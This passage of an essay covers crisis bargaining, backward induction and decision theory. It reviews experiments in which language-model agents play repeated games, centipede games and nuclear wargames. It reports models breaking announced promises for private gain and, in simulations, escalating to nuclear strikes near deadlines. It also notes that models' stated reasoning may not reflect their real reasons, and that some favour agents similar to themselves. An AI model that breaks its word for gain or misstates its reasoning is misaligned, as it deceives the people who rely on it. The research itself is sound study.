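In the second period, B could offer 10 and A could do no better than accept. By handing over 50, B would give up 40 more than it had to, so an agent that chose move by move would not do it.

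Gauthier calls a commitment like this an assurance, and illustrates it with two farmers. The first farmer's crops will ripen next week, and the second's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he has nothing to gain by returning the help. The neighbour can see this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. Gauthier thinks the first farmer has good reason to return the help, because even after a week of work he is better off than if he had never given the assurance. By the same test, B has good reason to pay, because it has 50 after paying 50 and would have had 25 without a believable promise.

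However, A has to be sure that B will pay. If B promises exactly 50 and there is any chance that it will pay only 10, A does better to attack. B can make up for some doubt by promising more. If it promises 60, A will accept as long as it is at least 80 per cent sure that B will pay. B can promise up to 75 without ending up worse off than after a war, and A would then have to be about 62 per cent sure. If A is less confident than that, B can't prevent the war even if it would certainly keep its promise.

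The declining side can also keep the peace by choosing a policy. When A's initial chance of winning is 0.7, A doesn't need to attack at once if B can predict that A will fight in the second period unless it receives 32. But B can predict this only if A really would turn down 31 and fight for 10.

### Whether a failed threat is pointless harm

Critics object that retaliation serves no useful purpose after deterrence has failed. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996) discusses this objection, and the philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), calls such retaliation useless harm. If A demands 65 and B fights, B loses 10 and A loses 15. When there are no later crises in which B's reputation could help it, the loss seems to achieve nothing.

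Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does so. Then the first, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit accepts that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but denies that it is rational to die rather than hand over the coconut.

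Gauthier had partly changed his view by then. In 1984 he had thought that if it was rational to make a threat, it was rational to carry it out. By 1994 he had noticed that an agent whose threat fails has learned that making the threat did not serve its aims. He now asked whether the agent would be better off carrying out its plan than if it had never made one. An assurance usually passes this test, but a single threat normally fails it, because carrying out the threat leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made it.

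A general policy of making threats can still pass. Suppose that B faces ten crises like the one-period crisis and refuses any offer below 40 in all of them. If eight opponents foresee this and two don't, B fights twice but still gets 8 × 40 + 2 × 25 = 370, compared with 250 if it had always accepted 25. But Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the agent that carried them out, because no policy could gain enough to make up for the disaster. Suicidal nuclear retaliation is an example.

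Parfit found this revision no better. If ignoring threats had once saved the islander's life, he would have benefited overall, so Gauthier's test would still require him to keep the coconut and die, even if, Parfit adds, a rescue party had just landed on the beach. It is hard to see why a past benefit should give him a reason to die now.

The revised test also has a drawback, which Gauthier himself describes. Suppose mutual help gives the first farmer 8 if he is lucky, which has a probability of 0.8, and 0 if he is not, while harvesting alone gives him 5. Giving an unconditional assurance would get him 6.4 on average, but under the revised test he won't honour it if he is unlucky. His neighbour would get 10 if help were certain, 8 on average if it depended on the first farmer's luck, and 9 from harvesting alone. The neighbour therefore refuses to help, and the first farmer is left with 5.

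An updateless agent would honour the assurance in both cases and get the 6.4. The defence of this choice doesn't rest on past benefits, so Parfit's rescue party doesn't directly answer it. The unlucky farmer is in the same position as the agent that owes Omega $100. Paying does him no good now, but he would never have had a chance at the better outcome if he were someone who wouldn't pay. Likewise, B cannot get 40 from opponents who predict it well if it would accept a low offer of 35, because they would know it would accept.

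This is a good reply when the predictions are accurate, but a failed threat is evidence that they were not. If A's demands don't depend on B's policy, fighting over 35 is the useless harm that Lewis described. The answer depends on how often opponents respond to the policy and how much harm a failure does.

Schwarz rejects the reply even when the predictions are good, because he doesn't accept that a choice is rational whenever people who make it do well. In one of his cases, a person sees two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind. People who leave the $1,000 mostly get the $1 million. Schwarz still thinks she should take both boxes, because that gives her $1,000 more whether or not she sees the $1 million.

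This disagreement matters less for predicting behaviour than for philosophy. Parfit agrees that a self-interested agent should acquire a useful disposition if it can. Both sides would therefore expect an agent that could change itself before a crisis to make itself keep promises and refuse low offers. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes describing such behaviour as cooperation with one's past self, without bringing in the theory of rational decision. The two sides disagree about an agent that has made no preparations and meets a low offer for the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares would say it should refuse if the other side predicted its answer, while Parfit would say it should accept.

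### Policies and outside devices

An agent that chooses a policy is easy to confuse with one that binds itself in advance. Suppose that B builds a machine that automatically starts a war if A demands more than 60. After A's demand, B has no decision left to make. A reasons back from what the machine will do and demands 60. Backward induction works here because the machine has changed the game tree. Odysseus also bound himself when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The AI agents in the Center on Long-Term Risk's model do so by locking in entire programs.

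When B has only a policy, the game tree doesn't change. B can still accept 35 and would gain 10 by doing so, but refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is why their agents don't need binding commitments. Such an agent could refuse a low offer under a policy it hadn't considered before the offer arrived, whereas a machine has to be in place before A moves.

A policy has a large practical disadvantage compared with a machine, because A can inspect a machine but can learn about a policy only by understanding how B reasons. Brams and Kilgour argue in *Optimal Deterrence* that Gauthier's calculations make sense only if prior commitments guarantee retaliation. If they are right, governments that want AI agents to deter anyone will have to rely on devices that guarantee retaliation.

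The distinction can be hard to draw for software. If a developer adds a filter that blocks any agreement giving B less than 40, the filter is a device. If the developer instead trains the agent until it refuses such agreements by itself, the agent could still reconsider and accept one when the offer comes. An analyst can put the filter in the game tree and solve the game as usual. For the trained agent, the analyst has to allow for some probability that B is an agent that refuses, like the committed fighter in the chain-store game.

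### Which threats to refuse

Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents using functional decision theory resist extortion, but such agents would still give in to some threats. In the one-period crisis, A can get 50 by fighting. If B's policy left A no more than 45, A would attack even if it had predicted B perfectly. A's readiness to fight at that point doesn't depend on what it expects B to concede, so refusing won't deter A. B should let A have at least 50. Above 50, the size of A's demand depends on what A thinks B will accept, so B can gain by refusing.

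The nuclear example, with a prize worth 100 and a war that would cost each side 1,000, is similar. Most versions of A would never start the war and would threaten it only if they expected B to give in, so B keeps the prize if it is known to refuse. But a few might make the threat whatever B's policy was, and start the war if B refused. Refusing is worth more to B than always giving in if this group makes up less than one in 11, or about 9 per cent, of its possible opponents.

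Suppose that A makes the threat even though it knows B has this policy. A is then very probably one of the few that mean it. If so, B will lose 1,000 if it refuses and only the prize if it gives in. An agent that chooses move by move gives in. Gauthier's revised test also favours giving in, unless the policy has brought B gains large enough to outweigh the war. An updateless agent refuses, provided that its prior put the share of such agents below 9 per cent and its policy makes no exception for this case.

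Much therefore depends on B's prior. If B's prior were 5 per cent and the true figure were 20 per cent, B would lose 120 on average by refusing. B could adopt a policy of giving in once it had seen opponents carry out several such threats. But opponents would then have a reason to carry out a few in disputes where doing so would harm them less.

B can also limit the damage by refusing only some of the time, as some supporters of policy-level reasoning suggest. To deter A from demanding more than 60, B only has to make sure that a larger demand gains A nothing on average. If A demands 75, B can accept with a probability of just under 40 per cent, since at exactly 40 per cent A would average 60 (0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50). If A demands 65, B can accept almost two times in three. A small misjudgement by A then leads to war less often than a large one. But this deters A only if A knows the probabilities,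 and it can't learn them from a single crisis, where it sees only whether B accepts or fights.

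## What language-model agents do when they know the end is coming

An agent that can do backward induction may still not act on the result. It might keep to a policy, care about its partner's payoff, or doubt that its opponent reasons the same way. Researchers can test what agents do by telling them in advance which round of a repeated game will be the last.

### One step and full unravelling

When players know which round is the last, backward induction predicts that they will refuse to cooperate from the first round on. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to help another player.

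To defect in the last round, a player only has to know that the round is the last and compare two payoffs. Defecting from round one, which game theorists call unravelling, requires a chain of predictions about the other players as long as the game. A model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth and last may only have compared the payoffs for that round.

Researchers sometimes credit a model with full backward induction when it has only reasoned about the last round. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent playing a three-round prisoner's dilemma as showing a sophisticated understanding of backward induction. In the last round, the agent, which ran on the model Mixtral, wrote that its opponent had cooperated twice and would probably do so again, that no rounds remained, and that it should therefore defect. But an opponent who reasoned backward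 would also defect in the last round, so the agent was expecting its opponent not to reason that way.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent became slightly less cooperative in round nine and played the exact best reply to its opponent in the final round. This is a little more than one step of backward induction, far short of the full unravelling in which cooperation collapses from the first round.

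A repeated game tests backward induction only if the players know when it ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own earlier version on this point. The earlier version compared the models' cooperation rate of 89 to 95 per cent in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with the constant defection that backward induction predicts, but nobody had told the models how many rounds there were. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the end is unknown, so the result was not evidence against backward induction.

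### War before the tenth period

Chupilkin made that comparison in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended if either attacked. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it did nothing and was attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games per condition. Every game had a limit of ten periods, but only some of the agents knew it.

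| When war began | Games with an unknown end | Games with a known end |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 51 | 60 |
| Period 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Periods 3 to 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Period 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 28 | 0 |

War broke out in 65 per cent of games when the end was unknown and in every game when it was known. Most of the increase came from Sonnet, which never attacked in its 20 games with an unknown end. GPT-5 fought in 19 of 20 such games and Gemini in 18, so their rates of war had little room to rise.

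If backward induction fully unravels cooperation, both sides should attack in period 1. Three quarters of the games with a known end ended in that period, but so did 51 of the 80 games with an unknown end. In those games, agents often argued that attacking would at least spare them the worst outcome, an argument that requires no thought about the last period. Backward induction may therefore explain few of the first-period wars.

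The 80 known-end games averaged 1.7 peaceful periods before war, but hardly any game was close to that average. In 60 of them, war came in period 1. The other 20 averaged 6.8 peaceful periods, so war usually came in about period 8. The agents in those 20 games attacked before the last period but did not carry the reasoning back to the start. Even copies of the same model often failed to anticipate each other. In 28 of the 80 games, one side attacked while the other did nothing.

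Backward induction may not imply unravelling in this game. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers, and the published prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs add up over the periods. Suppose they do, and the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. An agent that attacks a peaceful opponent in period 9 gets 4 and ends the game. If both wait, each gets 3 in period 9 and 2 from mutual attack in period 10, a total of 5. Peace until the last period is then also subgame perfect. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is better in every period.

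Agents gave explicit backward-induction arguments in 27.3 per cent of their written explanations when they knew when the game would end, compared with 1.2 per cent when they didn't. Gemini reasoned from period 10 back to period 1 and concluded that attacking from the start was the only subgame perfect strategy. That conclusion is correct if only the final outcome counts, but wrong with the numbers above. The explanations are weak evidence of why the agents attacked, because the answer format put the action before the reasoning, so an agent could have chosen first and found the argument afterwards.

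Chupilkin also let agents exchange public messages in games with an unknown end, which cut the share ending in war to 42.5 per cent. No condition combined messages with a known end, although real crises often have both talks and deadlines.

### Cooperating in round ten

Affonso found much larger differences between models. The 25 models played ten-round games of cooperation, mostly variants of the prisoner's dilemma and games with a shared pot. The prompts included the current round number and the total number of rounds. People in such games usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the final round.

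| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 Nano came closest to full unravelling. Affonso interprets this as the model treating each round as a separate decision to defect, so it probably wasn't reasoning further ahead than the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, also defected most of the time from the start. All the games had a known end, so the results can't show whether either model would have cooperated without one.

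Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro with the players in the 1982 reputation models, who cooperate to keep their opponents cooperating and then exploit them at the end. The Gemini 3 models did write about trust and reputation until round nine and about defecting in round ten. But a model could produce the same pattern by following a simple rule of cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

The choice of opponents makes it hard to tell these apart. Gemini 3 Pro and the other frontier models played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in round one and then copies its opponent's last move. In the standard version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the totals against tit-for-tat over ten rounds:

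| Strategy | Points |
|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 14 |
| Cooperate in every round | 30 |
| Defect in the last two rounds | 30 |
| Defect in the last round only | 32 |

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the best reply to tit-for-tat, and full unravelling would earn a much lower payoff. A model that recognised its opponent was playing tit-for-tat would have had no reason to unravel, however well it could reason backward. Gemini 3 Flash, which also played against other models and copies of itself, showed a similar sharp drop in cooperation in the last round.

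The Opus models' behavior is harder to explain. A failure to use backward induction can't fully explain their cooperation in the last round, because defecting in that round requires no induction. Either Opus was pursuing a goal besides its own points, or it didn't take into account which round it was in. Its written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round, which suggests a preference for cooperation. Affonso leans towards that explanation but can't rule out that the models were not inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

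The figure of 57 per cent partly reflects Opus's opponents, some of which always defected. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after an opponent defected. If those rates also held in round ten, Opus would have cooperated 57 per cent of the time if about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Opus may therefore have reciprocated nearly all cooperation in the last round, as it did over the whole game.

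An agent that had adopted reciprocity as a policy would do the same. But the programs could not predict what Opus would do, so the policy gave it no advantage in round ten. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by telling Opus that its opponent is a program with no interests. A model that cooperates out of concern for its partner should then defect in the last round, while one that ignores the round number should behave as before.

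Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the Claude results. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round ten as in round nine, and the Sonnet model in Chupilkin's games went from never going to war to doing so every time once it knew when the game would end. Teo's Qwen models, by contrast, showed no last-round defection.

Each frontier model played each program only once in each game, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also change quickly between versions, and they do not move steadily towards the equilibrium as models improve. Average cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

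People tend to defect earlier in finite games as they play more of them, and language-model agents might do the same. *SODE* (2026) proposes testing this by tracking the round in which agents first defect.

### Passing in the centipede game

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the centipede game, in which taking ends the game and passing lets the pot grow. The pot started at 40 and grew by 40 a turn for six turns, and whoever took got three quarters of it. If nobody took, the players got nothing in one version and equal halves in the other. Backward induction predicts taking on the first move in both versions.

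Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B took at almost every point. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B scored below 23 per cent on a test of whether they understood the rules, so their play is poor evidence of backward induction.

GPT-5.4 always took from the third move onward, but did not reliably take before that. If A is certain to take at move three, B gets 60 by taking at move two and 30 by passing. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have stopped the induction a step or two short. GPT-5.1, released less than six months earlier, always passed in the version with equal halves, even on the last move, where taking would have given it three quarters of the pot.

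Most models played much the same whichever way the game ended. Backward induction predicts this for a player who takes at once, but the ending matters a great deal for a player who passes. People passed more often when they could hope for an equal split.

Saponara and colleagues didn't let the models reason before answering, and calculated each choice from the probabilities of the first word of the answer. The experiment measures a model's immediate response, so the same model might take earlier if it could work through the game. Models generally passed more when told to give more weight to the other player's payoff, so an operator's instructions could also change how early an agent defects.

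### Nuclear crises with a deadline

A deadline in a simulated crisis works like a known last round, although the payoffs are much less clear. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

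GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne scored escalation on a scale where tactical nuclear strikes begin at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak score per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline.

In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the final turn, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it did. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, but GPT-5.2 threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won.

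GPT-5.2's opponents also knew about the deadline, but they predicted its last moves from its earlier ones. A player using backward induction would have first worked out what a losing side would do on its last turn. GPT-5.2's escalation is consistent with one step of reasoning about the end of the game, a step its opponents failed to foresee.

None of the language models made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions. In a crisis bargaining model, a side that expects to lose a war gives up part of the prize to avoid fighting.

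Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. There is also no equilibrium to compare the models' behaviour with. Payne had both sides move at the same time partly because taking turns would reduce a crisis to a simple backward-induction problem.

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found much less escalation in a different wargame. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

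League and Dawson suggest that the goals a game gives its players may contribute more to escalation than the models' dispositions do. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's both in its goals and in letting players write their own moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. But their suggestion is consistent with backward induction, which starts from the value of each possible ending. If an operator tells an agent to win the dispute, the agent may place almost no value on a compromise, and with a deadline it can't keep waiting.

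In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game, which researchers saw as a sign of recall. An agent that repeats history like this isn't reasoning backward from the last move.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the last decision. A model takes over in the tenth and final round, after nine fixed rounds of escalation. Only its side has nuclear weapons, and launching them always gives the highest payoff. The researchers vary only the language of the prompt. An agent that just compared payoffs would launch in every language, so if a model's choice depended on the language, something besides the payoffs would be affecting it.

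### Offers, ultimatums and the option to fight

No published experiment appears to have put language models in a crisis bargaining game, where they can divide a prize or fight over it at a known cost. Chupilkin's agents could fight but couldn't make offers, while the agents in Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations could make offers for up to ten rounds but had no option to fight.

*Age of LLM* (2026) comes closer, with a war game in which models can also negotiate. The models accepted only 3 of 59 ultimatums and 1 of 14 peace proposals. The scoring encouraged these refusals, so they may not show a failure to bargain. A win was worth 3 points, while peace gave each side 1. If a defeat is worth nothing, a side should refuse peace whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above one in three. Two evenly matched sides would both refuse unless they saw at least a one in three chance that neither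 would win. A decisive war produced 3 points in total and peace only 2, whereas war in a crisis bargaining model destroys value.

The two-period crisis would be a better test and easy to run. A researcher could give A's agent the numbers and vary how far its chance of winning falls from 0.8. An agent that reasons backward would attack before a large fall but accept a good offer before a small one. A short-sighted agent would settle in both cases, and one that copied the familiar story of declining powers would attack in both.

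Researchers would also have to repeat the test as models change. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the known-end experiments are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both companies have since released more capable ones. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 played the centipede game so differently that results for one version are a poor guide to the next.

### Promises the models had not made

If models reasoned at the level of policies, they might keep a useful promise even when breaking it would benefit them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on promises in six single-round games. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its real action in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

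Many of these broken promises hurt nobody. Models broke their promises 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. An example of the second case is a game where three players can each put up to five tokens into a shared pot, and each token pays 0.5 to every player. A player who promises five tokens and contributes none gains 2.5, and each of the others loses 2.5.

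When the models broke a promise, their written reasoning usually didn't acknowledge it. Shi and colleagues think most of the models were maximising their payoffs without reflection, and that deliberate deception was less common. An agent that reasons move by move would treat a promise the same way, since an announcement that doesn't affect the payoffs gives it no reason to act differently.

But the experiment is weak evidence against policy-level reasoning. The researchers wrote the promises themselves and told the models to maximise their payouts. The models had not used the promises to win anyone's trust, and had no later round in which to benefit from keeping them. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they wrote themselves, which is plausible but untested. A model free to choose its promise might choose one it was willing to keep.

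Even an agent that usually keeps its word could fail to prevent a war. In the two-period crisis where A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, B can't secure peace unless A is at least about 62 per cent sure that B will keep its promise. In one-round games, the models passed up a gain at the group's expense about that often, but such games are a poor guide to how they would behave in a crisis.

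## What training rewards

Because models change so quickly, this section considers what kind of reasoner training tends to produce. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. It doesn't need a theory of rational choice to learn this way. Training improves its behaviour on average across the situations it encounters, so its choices in situations that rarely arise get little correction.

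In the one-period crisis, war is worth 25 to B. Suppose that B's agent would fight rather than accept less than 40, and that A demands 65, leaving B 35, in one training game out of 1,000. By fighting in that game, B loses 10 compared with accepting, or an average of 0.01 per game. If A never makes that demand, B loses nothing by being willing to fight, and nothing in training removes that willingness.

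### A game with two offers

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) showed in *Learning To Be Imperfect* that learning can settle on outcomes that backward induction rules out. In their smallest example, a proposer makes a high or a low offer. The responder always accepts a high offer but can refuse a low one. The proposer's payoff comes first:

| | Responder would accept a low offer | Responder would refuse a low offer |
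|---|---|---|
| High offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

By backward induction, the responder accepts a low offer because 1 is better than 0, so the proposer makes a low offer and gets 3. But if more than a third of responders would refuse, a low offer earns the proposer less than 2 on average, and a high offer is better. When proposers make high offers, responders lose nothing by planning to refuse low ones.

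Gale and colleagues imagine large populations of proposers and responders who meet at random, with strategies spreading when they earn more than average. Let x be the share of proposers who make high offers and y the share of responders who would accept low ones. The shares change at these rates:

change in x = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

change in y = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The last factor in the second line, 1 − x, is the share of proposers who make low offers. When it is close to zero, responders almost never have to act on their plans, so acceptance spreads very slowly even if many of them would refuse.

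Mistakes by proposers and responders have opposite effects. Suppose a few players pick up a habit from some other game and choose at random. Proposers' mistakes produce low offers, which responders lose by refusing, while responders' mistakes keep bringing back players who would refuse. When mistakes are rare, high offers can last if responders make them more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers. If responders make them ten times as often, the population can settle where about 47 per cent of responders would refuse a low offer, and such an offer would then earn a proposer only about 1.6.

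In a fuller version with 40 units to divide, backward induction predicts an offer of 1. Starting from an even spread of strategies, simulated proposers ended up offering 7 when both sides made mistakes equally often and 9 when responders made more. They offered 1 when proposers made mistakes a hundred times as often as responders. Gale and colleagues expect responders to make more mistakes because players take less care when less is at stake, and a responder who rarely gets low offers loses little by planning badly for them.

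The one-period crisis has the same structure if A can demand only 60 or 65. Demanding 60 gives A 60 for certain, while demanding 65 gives it 65 if B accepts and a war worth 50 if B refuses. Demanding 65 is therefore better for A only if more than two thirds of the Bs it meets would accept. A population of learning agents could settle on 60 without anyone choosing a policy of refusing less than 40.

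Akdeniz and van Veelen object in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that this result comes mainly from bias in the mutations, the random changes of strategy. In the two-offer game, mistaken responders refuse half the time, which is enough to deter low offers. If nearly all of them accepted, the threat would disappear. Gale and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an even mix of responders would no longer deter a low offer if its acceptance were worth 5 to the proposer instead of 3.

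There is no reason to expect a language model's mistakes to split evenly. Its response to a demand it never met in training depends on the text it learned from and on how lessons from other situations carry over. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* that play in the ultimatum game varied by model, by the stakes, and by whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Some models came close to the rational prediction. A developer therefore couldn't infer from successful training how a particular model responds to low offers, and would have to test it.

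### Testing every position

A developer can also design training to test threats. Opponents can deliberately make unusual demands, or training games can begin mid-crisis, just after A has demanded 65. A program that searches ahead from each position, as chess programs do, would compare accepting 35 with fighting for 25 and accept. All these methods push an agent towards subgame perfection, because they make it choose well at points that ordinary play would rarely reach.

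The model of Gale and colleagues supports this argument. In it, empty threats disappear when proposers make frequent mistakes. They also disappear when every responder switches at once to the better reply, because even a tiny loss then changes behaviour. Gale and colleagues also expect that random shocks would move a population to the subgame perfect equilibrium over a very long time.

But in the simulations that started from an even spread, offers first levelled off at 7 or 9, even in the runs that eventually reached 1. A developer who stopped training when behaviour looked stable could release an agent whose threats would have disappeared with more training.

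B's own experiments are also not enough, because B can try different replies to a demand of 65 only if A makes that demand. A board game program can generate an enormous number of positions for itself, but for a crisis conducted in ordinary language, the developer has to think of the unusual demands or build an opponent that will.

### Opponents who predict the agent

These methods assume that an opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects the agent to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a developer who tests a self-driving car by switching it at random between careful and aggressive driving. The developer would probably find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the slower journeys. But once such cars are common and always careful, other drivers may learn that they can safely cut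 in front of them. The developer's test can't detect this problem, because the other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day.

The researchers' main example is Newcomb's problem, which is Schwarz's case of the two boxes except that the predictor's box is closed. The predictor has filled that box only if it expected the person to take it alone ("one-boxing") rather than take the open box too ("two-boxing").

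Bell and colleagues give a learning program a version of Newcomb's problem in which the closed box is worth 10 when full and the open box is worth 5. The predictor knows the program's policy, so if the program one-boxes with probability p, the closed box is full with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Because two-boxing earns 5 more whatever p is, the program does it more and more often until p reaches zero. The program then earns 5, while one that always one-boxed would earn 10.

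Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this for programs that estimate the value of each action in each situation. If such a program settles on a policy while still trying every action, and its estimates become accurate, then every action the policy uses must be the best one available given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, because a program known to one-box would gain 5 by taking both boxes. But if the program stops experimenting, it can keep one-boxing, because it never learns what two-boxing would bring.

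Some programs never settle on a policy. In one of the paper's examples, a person must choose between two cities. Death can predict her policy, and she dies if he is waiting in the city she picks. Her only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't follow that policy, so it can't converge on any.

The theorem doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models. But basic versions of these methods also compare actions drawn from a single policy, and in this example two-boxing beats one-boxing by 5 under any policy.

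Comparing whole policies changes the result. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values directly to policies come to choose the best one. A developer who trains several agents and keeps the one with the highest average score makes a similar comparison, and would keep a one-boxer if the test included good predictors. Training could therefore push agents towards choosing move by move, while developers choosing among the finished agents could favour one closer to an updateless agent.

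In a crisis, learning of the first kind may remove the promises that prevent wars while leaving untested threats in place. B never has to carry out a successful threat, so the threat may survive unless A tests it, but B has to keep a successful promise in every game. In the two-period crisis, the promise that prevents war requires B to hand over 50 in the second period when it could offer 10. A program that learns the value of each action will soon offer 10, and once A can predict this, A attacks in the first period.

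The result of training also depends heavily on who assigns the reward. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to get a high score from an overseer. Such an agent uses one decision theory to choose its actions, while the overseer may use another to score them. An overseer who considered only what B gained by fighting after the demand arrived would mark down B's refusal, but one who considered how well agents with B's policy do on average might not.

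### Stated views on Newcomb's problem

A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem is weaker evidence than its behaviour, but researchers have measured opinions more often. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes a December 2024 study in which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models with higher scores on their decision theory questions or on general tests were more likely to recommend one-boxing. The post extends the comparison to models from early 2026, which one-boxed but also chose to smoke in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Functional decision theory recommends both choices.

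In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* also found that every model tested endorsed one-boxing. None explicitly cited functional decision theory, though some reasoned in a similar way. Others preferred evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the rest of the world. According to the post, the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

More recent models give more consistent answers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each favored functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. The post's main experiment used reinforcement learning to train another model, Kimi K2.6, in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. After training, Kimi's answers were 3.4 times as likely to endorse causal decision theory, which values an action only by its effects. This fits Bell and colleagues'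 theory, because defecting earns a higher reward whatever the twin does. It also shows that training on many strategic games might change the other models' answers.

A model's answers to attitude questions can be misleading about which decision theory it accepts. DTBench, a test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, according to Epoch AI. One attitude question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that her new agent will learn to behave more as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as support for causal decision theory. But *Opus 4.7 Part 1* points out that a model could give that answer without accepting the theory.

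*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that language models can become more cooperative when they receive a signal that the other player is similar to them. One of the study's measures of similarity is how often two agents give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. A model might cooperate because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice, as policy-level reasoning suggests. It might also favour agents like itself, in which case it would cooperate even with one that was certain to defect.

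### Training towards equilibrium

Developers can also reward equilibrium play directly. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on a narrow task, to find equilibria in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. One version learned from a solver's correct answers. Another received only a score based on exploitability, the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply. Exploitability is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

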